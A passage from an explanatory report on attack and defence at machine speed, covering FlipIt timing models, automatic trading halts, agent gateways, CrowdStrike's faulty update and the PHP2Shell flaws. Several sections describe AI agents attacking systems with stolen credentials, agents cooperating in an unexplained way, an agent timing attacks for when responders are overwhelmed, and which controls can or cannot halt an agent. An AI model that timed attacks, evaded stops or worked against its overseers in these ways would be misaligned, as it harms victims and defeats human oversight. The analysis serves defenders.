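The model also assumes that a reset fully restores control and that harm depends only on how long the attacker has control. The second assumption suits a server that criminals use to send spam much better than a store of medical records, which an attacker can copy within minutes of taking control.

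### Striking when the response is slow

An attacker can also gain time by choosing when to act. On 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome hijacked the plane and flew it to Geneva, landing at 6:02 a.m. No Swiss fighters met it, because the Swiss Air Force did not then fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays, during lunch breaks or at weekends.

Farhang and Grossklags open their paper with this case because it separates detection from reaction. Detection was quick because the co-pilot himself told ground control about the hijacking, but the reaction failed. They note that he had probably had many earlier opportunities, so someone in his position could have timed the hijacking to avoid the fighters, though they do not claim that he did.

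If the air force was available for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, a hijacker who chose a time at random would meet fighters about 24% of the time, but one who knew the hours could always avoid them. Average response times can mislead when an attacker can choose when to strike. A security team may usually respond within 20 minutes, but an attacker who strikes on a Friday evening can use Schwartau's unattended weekend. An AI agent loses very little by waiting, and it could also wait for a day like 29 October, when the response firms were already at capacity.

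Farhang and Grossklags build a game that combines FlipIt with protection, detection and reaction times. The attacker launches an attack every A days, and each one takes P days to succeed. The defender checks the system every C days. A check finds nothing if the attack hasn't yet succeeded, which they acknowledge is a pessimistic assumption. If it has, the defender needs D days to detect the intruder and R days to remove them.

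If the defender checks often enough, so that C is no more than A − P − D − R, then

defender's share of the time = (A − C/2 − D − R) / A.

If checks are rare, so that C is at least A + P + D + R, then

defender's share of the time = (A + 2P) / (2C).

The first formula doesn't contain the protection time, and the second doesn't contain the detection or reaction time. When P is zero, the second formula is the same as FlipIt's formula for a slow defender.

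For example, suppose the protection time P is one day, the detection time D is one day and the reaction time R is two days. If attacks come every 30 days and the defender checks every 10, the defender has control 73% of the time. Halving the detection and reaction times raises this to 78%, while doubling the protection time changes nothing.

If attacks come every 5 days and the defender checks only every 30, the defender's share falls to 12%. Halving the detection and reaction times no longer helps, because the next attacker arrives long before the next check. Doubling the protection time raises the share to 15%, and checking every 15 days raises it to 23%.

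So a company that has invested in fast response may stop benefiting from it when attacks become more frequent. It would have to look for intruders more often before removing them quickly could help again.

### When learning beats repetition

Defenders learn, and one fix can block a whole class of attacks, but all these calculations assume that defenders repair the same damage again and again. When Railway extended its 48-hour hold after the PocketOS deletion, it protected all its customers at once. In August 2004 Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on its firewall by default. The firewall blocked the kind of unrequested connection that the Blaster worm had used to spread the year before.

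In Little's law, a repair shortens W, the time a breach stays open, for one breach, while a general fix reduces λ, the rate of new breaches. Suppose the attacker who makes three attacks a day relies on a single flaw, and every company installs a fix on day 20. The attacker makes 60 breaches, compared with 1,095 in a year without the fix, and defenders close the last of the 60 two weeks after the fix.

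Over the long run, this objection has usually been right. Attackers have to find new methods to keep going, and learning protects defenders when they close classes of flaw faster than attackers find them. If the attacker finds a new class every 40 days on average and defenders close each one 10 days after its first use, Little's law gives an average of 0.25 usable classes at a time. If the discoveries come at random, the attacker has no working method 78% of the time. If AI shortens the average gap between discoveries to 4 days, the average number of usable classes rises to 2.5, and the attacker is without a method only 8% of the time.

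Attackers also learn. *QFlip* (2019) describes a FlipIt player that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adapt its timing to its opponent's. Either side could use this method, but the attacker may have more information to learn from. For example, an attacker can tell that a password has been reset when the stolen one stops working.

A general fix also has to reach nearly everyone. If 10,000 companies share a flaw and 90% of them install the fix, 1,000 are still vulnerable. An attacker who hits three a day would have targets for eleven months.

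Van Dijk and colleagues also point out that patching a machine doesn't remove an attacker who got in through a previously unknown flaw, although reinstalling the software does. If a company installs the fix on day 20, a hidden account that an attacker created on day 12 may still be there.

Busy defenders may not have time to learn from attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI repaired its shared service in only hours, but the repair left the agents' cooperation unexplained. A response firm that is turning victims away will probably also put off the slower work of finding out what its recent cases had in common.

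The most important limit on learning from attacks is how much damage the early ones do. If one attack in a thousand is ruinous and defenders close each class of attack after 60 attempts, the chance of ruin from any one class is about 6%. After twelve classes it is about 51%, even though the defenders learned from every one. If the worst attack would cause the loss of only a week's work, learning from attacks is adequate.

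Defenders can avoid harm if they find a flaw before attackers do. In October 2026, researchers used AI to find long-hidden vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Claims Journal reports that governments in Europe responded by taking websites offline on 21 October. Visitors can't use a website while it is offline, but attackers can't break into it either, which gives its owners time to install a fix.

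## Automatic stops and AI defenders

The governments that took their websites offline in October 2026 had to decide on the day, with little time to check the facts. People can also make such a decision in advance and leave a machine to carry it out. The main reply to worries about machine speed is that when one machine starts a harm in seconds, another can stop it just as fast, provided that people have already decided how it should respond.

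### Deciding before the attack

A pre-authorised response is a stop or isolation that a machine carries out under a rule people approved beforehand. For example, a bank's computer might hold all payments from an account for an hour if the account pays more than 20 new recipients within a minute. Managers can spend weeks debating whether 20 is the right number without slowing the response, because they settle the rule before any theft begins.

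Automatic stops can prevent a great deal of harm when the harm compounds. Harm that doubles every 10 minutes grows 4,096-fold during a two-hour response, but by less than 4% if a rule stops it after 30 seconds. The rule works only if the harm triggers it. A thief who pays 15 new recipients a minute never triggers the bank's rule, so the bank has to wait for somebody to notice.

### The five-second pause in Chicago

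The best-known success of an automatic stop came during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. It involved the E-Mini, a contract traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the final report by staff of the two US market regulators. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 in all, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000.

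Very fast trading programs made up some of the difference, but they mostly passed the contracts among themselves. In the last 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's Stop Logic software halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price falls below some level, so a fall can trigger sales that cause a further fall. According to IFM, a training body for the futures industry, the software pauses trading when such a chain would push the price outside a preset range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. When trading resumed, the selling pressure had eased and more buyers had appeared. The price steadied and then recovered.

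The pause interrupted the reaction of many programs to one another, but the program that had been selling continued to sell until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. The pause probably helped, because the contract reached its low for the day just as the pause began, though a single case isn't enough to prove that the price would otherwise have kept falling.

Individual company shares had no equivalent pause across all exchanges. Buyers for many of them disappeared at about 2:45, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that moved sharply, but other exchanges did not, so orders could go to them and the market as a whole didn't slow. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that this difference made matters worse.

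In June 2010 the SEC approved a uniform rule for these pauses, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). If a covered share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange would halt trading in it for five minutes. Price bands have since replaced that rule. They block trades too far from a share's recent average price and trigger a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge of the band.

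Separate rules halt the whole US stock market when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, under the same condition |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On the first, 9 March, the index still closed 7.6% down. A pause can interrupt programs that are reacting to one another, but investors with good reason to sell will still want to sell 15 minutes later.

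### Which conditions AI agents meet

The Chicago pause had a trigger that a computer could measure, and the CME could stop all E-Mini trading because every trade went through it. The pause also did little harm and was easy to reverse, since traders lost only five seconds before the exchange restarted trading. These conditions hold for AI agents in some settings but not in others.

| Condition | An agent that meets it | An agent that doesn't |
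|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Tries to delete a production database | Changes one supplier's bank account number |
| One place to stop it | Runs on its developer's servers | Runs as copies on stolen computers |
| Cheap, reversible pause | Is writing code that nobody needs until tomorrow | Is controlling a chemical plant |

A company can limit how much an agent does even when nobody can define a wrongful action. An agent allowed to delete 200 files an hour would need nearly seven months to delete a million, which gives people time to judge which deletions are mistakes. A limit helps much less when a single action can do the harm, such as emailing the payroll file to a stranger.

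Whether an agent can be stopped from one place depends largely on who runs its model. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude must send a request to a server for each new step, so whoever controls that server can halt the agent by refusing the next request. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used in its investigation, can be downloaded, so no one controls every copy. A company can still block an agent built on GLM-5.2 at its own network, but the agent can still act elsewhere.

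The harm a pause causes depends on what the agent is doing at that moment. A program stopped halfway through moving customer records between two systems may leave some records in both and some in neither. Designers can reduce this problem by making an agent work in small steps, each of which either finishes or has no effect, but they need to do so before anyone has to stop the agent.

### Machine-checked legal and policy limits

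Two proposals from 2026 would extend automatic stops from a few dangerous commands to everything an agent does at work. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) describes a gateway between a company's AI systems and its data. The gateway would intercept each action, score its risk and then permit it, block it, modify it (for example by removing personal data) or hold it for a person to review. It is meant to decide in under a tenth of a second. At a tenth of a second per action, an agent that takes 5,000 actions would be delayed by about eight minutes in total, which most companies could tolerate.

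Nobody has tested the design in use. It assumes that an agent's actions pass through the gateway, but Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite surveys suggesting that companies actively monitor only about half of their agents. The design includes software to search for the rest. Actions held for review would also have to wait for a person, so the gateway would be as fast as claimed only for actions that its rules can settle without review.

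Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the check should cover legal authority as well as company policy. An agent may have the password to a purchasing system without having the right to commit its owner to a contract. They propose a public register that ties every agent to an identified person or company. Each entry would have an attached legal document that a computer can evaluate, and the system would consult this document and the law in force at the time whenever the agent acted. If a company authorised its agent to spend up to €5,000, the check would refuse a €20,000 order. If the company withdrew the authority altogether, every later check would fail.

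This could help with mistakes by agents whose owners want to obey the law. It would also show who owns an agent. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it in July, which slowed the response. But the proposal assumes that owners register their agents, that other organisations turn unregistered ones away, and that people can write legal duties in a form that software applies correctly. That is much harder for a duty like "take reasonable care" than for "pay no more than €5,000". Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and leave testing the framework for future work.

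Attackers are the hardest case for both designs. A criminal would not choose to register an agent or send its traffic through the victim's gateway. The agents in July used stolen credentials, which make an intruder's request look like one from an authorised user. A gateway could still catch such a request if the action broke a rule, so limits on what each account may do matter more than checks on who is using it.

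### False alarms and provoked shutdowns

An automatic stop acts on false alarms as promptly as on real ones. Suppose a rule cuts off an employee's laptop for 15 minutes whenever it behaves suspiciously, and is wrong 20 times a day at a cost of $20 each time. The mistakes cost $146,000 a year. If the rule prevents a $1 million attack once every five years, it saves $200,000 a year on average and is worth having. If the same rule shut down a payment system at $10,000 a time, its mistakes would cost $73 million a year. So companies can afford rules that act on slight suspicion when the pauses are cheap, but need much better evidence before they automate expensive ones.

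An automatic stop can encourage the selling it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading across the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January prices fell far enough to trigger both halts within half an hour of the market opening. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, in its first week of use.

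Attackers can also trigger a stop on purpose. Many companies lock an account after five wrong passwords. Someone who knows the usernames of 2,000 employees can lock them all out with 10,000 wrong guesses, which takes about 17 minutes at ten guesses a second. The company could instead slow down repeated guesses, which would obstruct the attacker almost as much and the employees much less.

People make the same kind of decision under pressure. In May 2021, criminals infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, with ransomware. Staff shut down the whole pipeline within about an hour of finding the ransom note, fearing the attack might spread to the equipment that ran it. They began restarting it five days later. The shutdown was a sensible precaution, but it also stopped the fuel when the attackers had reached only the business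 computers. If the shutdown had been automatic, an attacker who knew what triggered it could have planned to cause it.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

Defensive automation can also fail without any attacker. CrowdStrike sells software that runs deep inside Windows, where it can catch malicious programs early. The company sends the software frequent small updates describing new methods of attack, so customers' computers can detect them within minutes. Machine-speed attacks seem to require this kind of fast, automatic defence.

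At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update. It caused the company's software to look for 21 pieces of information when it had only 20, and the attempt to read the missing one crashed Windows. CrowdStrike used a program to check updates before release, but a bug in that program let this one through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. That was quick compared with the responses in earlier sections, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction. Someone had to start each of these in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often after finding a long recovery key for an encrypted disk. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and nearly all the affected computers were back online after about ten days.

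If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours of work. The automatic system could send the faulty update to millions of computers at once, but it could not undo the update as quickly. The first crash did all the harm to each computer, so withdrawing the update helped only the computers that had not yet received it.

The usual remedy is to release updates in stages, which CrowdStrike adopted afterwards. If the company had sent the update to 1% of computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed rather than 8.5 million. The other 99% would have had to wait an hour for protection. That delay is worth accepting for most attacks, but it is too long for a worm like Slammer, which infected nearly all its targets within ten minutes.

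An AI defender would face the same choice more often. If it is allowed to isolate computers, cancel passwords and rewrite firewall rules across a whole company, the effects of one wrong conclusion can spread as quickly as CrowdStrike's file did. Companies can limit the damage by capping how many machines it may change in an hour, as they would for any other agent.

### The dispute over who gains more

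If defenders accept these drawbacks and automate as much as attackers do, they might hold their own or even come out ahead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the best-known case for this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years and, in one ending, kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

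Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI vast new powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argues that a world that can cure ageing by 2029 should also be able to install better air filters. He suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise have infected 15 others, they would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

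The numbers are guesses, but better air has an important advantage because a filter that is already running needs no time to detect a threat or react to it. Buterin calls this approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down every wolf.

Buterin makes a similar argument about software. At first, an attacker whose tool for finding flaws is better than anyone else's will find many of them. But once such tools are widely available, developers can run them on every program before releasing it, leaving attackers little to find. He expects flaws to remain where people's intentions are hard to define, or where security matters less. He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among security experts, and he still favours slowing down the development of superhuman AI.

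Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that armour isn't always practical, and that societies deal with murder by catching murderers rather than giving everyone body armour. He also doubts that the defences would exist in time, since nobody could build some of them until an AI was capable enough to help, and by then a hostile AI might already be working to undermine the builders. In the same discussion, Abram Demski points out that if the best AI systems are all on the same side, they could produce poor versions of whatever defences would stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead, nobody had built an AI before the problem appeared to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

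Tom Davidson is more hopeful, arguing that defenders who are six months behind could still catch up because physical infrastructure takes years to build. This is reasonable for factories and armies, but it applies much less to software, since a model that is six months ahead can attack existing computers without building anything.

Much of this dispute concerns superhuman AI, but some objections also apply to ordinary security teams and tools. A defender has to fix a flaw on every machine, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. A defender also has to keep services running, so an update that breaks a hospital's booking system counts as a failure even if it fixes the flaw.

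Defenders also need permission. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that defensive AI must obey the law while hostile AI can ignore it. In March 2021, Microsoft disclosed flaws in its Exchange email software that attackers were using to leave hidden ways into servers. The FBI could remove many of these remotely, but it needed a court's approval to access other people's computers, and it announced the operation six weeks after the disclosure. Such rules exist for good reasons. In 2003, somebody released a worm that tried to remove the Blaster worm and install Microsoft's fix, but its own traffic overloaded networks.

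Because of these delays, equal access to AI does not speed up both sides equally. Suppose that fixing a flaw everywhere takes 100 days, with 40 spent finding it and writing the fix and 60 spent on approval and installation. If AI does the first part 50 times faster, the whole job still takes about 61 days, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. An intruder who spends most of the time thinking gains much more speed from the same AI.

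### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP emergency tested both sides of this argument. PHP runs on about 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). In 2024 researchers found several worrying flaws in it, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, developed working attacks on two flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade.

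The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes one of the two flaws. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Under certain conditions, either flaw let an attacker run code on the server without a password.

Calif told the foundation about the flaws, and the people involved kept them secret for months while the largest hosting companies prepared. Then details leaked. The project released its fixes on 21 October, a day early, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), as governments across Europe were taking servers offline. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that warnings spread through the news and social media, and that organisations around the world hurried to respond.

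One supplier, Chainguard, sent out fixes before the agreed date. Its chief executive justified this by citing reports that attacks had begun. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not hold up and that releasing the fixes early was the wrong decision. An early fix protects the supplier's own customers, but attackers can study it to find the flaw in everyone else's servers.

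Some attackers started before the fixes were released anyway. Amazon detected the first attempts on 17 October, four days earlier, and mass activity followed soon after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By the next day, there had been millions of attempts (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*). Most apparently failed. On 30 October, Whittaker wrote that the secrecy had largely held and that defenders had mostly averted a wave of mass break-ins.

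*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China nonetheless compromised 24 firewalls in attacks on targets in four countries and got into a network connected to the US government. Ferreira (2026), in the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the attack as ravaging servers, which fits poorly with the other reports. The number of known victims may still rise, because spies who broke in on 17 October and stayed for 122 days, the median for espionage, would not be discovered until mid-February 2027.

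Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. The mild outcome doesn't settle this, because the shutdowns may have contributed to it. If a day offline costs a site $5,000 and a break-in would cost $1 million, closing for the day is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of a break-in by more than half a percentage point. On 21 October, details were circulating and attacks were under way, so many site owners could reasonably have expected a reduction that large. A tax office would have needed a much larger reduction to justify closing on the day returns were due.

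This case supports Buterin's argument fairly well. Researchers using AI found the working attacks and had months to prepare defences before most criminals knew about them. Central control also helped. *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Stewart, 2026) reports that WordPress.com protected all the sites it hosts without their owners having to do anything.

The rest of the web shows why the critics worry, since many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Whittaker expected patching to continue for some time. The project's fixes covered four recent versions, so the owner of an older server might have to upgrade first and risk breaking the site. Whittaker also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. If the two flaws had been easier to exploit, the millions of attempts might have led to many more break-ins before the owners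 of small sites heard about them.

Approval was slow too. Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026) reports that the foundation had known about one of the flaws since 2024, but for months its developers could not agree on a fix. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) attributes the delay to decisions by consensus and a shortage of specialists. A faster tool for finding flaws would not have prevented this delay, since people had already found the flaw.

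Buterin's long-run prediction applies once developers have searched their code with such tools, and PHP is still a long way from that. On 19 November the project fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete October fix, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more coordinated emergencies as people search old software with AI. Each fix permanently removes a flaw from the servers that install it, but attackers can also use the fix to learn where to look on servers that don't.

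How long this period lasts may depend on how many people are available to check the discoveries. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a small team of volunteers and contractors handles reports of flaws in PHP, and that no report gets a verdict until one of them has read it and tried to reproduce the problem. AI can produce reports much faster than the team can check them. The team could remove the wait by letting AI judge the reports and release the fixes unread, but a mistake like CrowdStrike's could then reach a large share of the world's websites.
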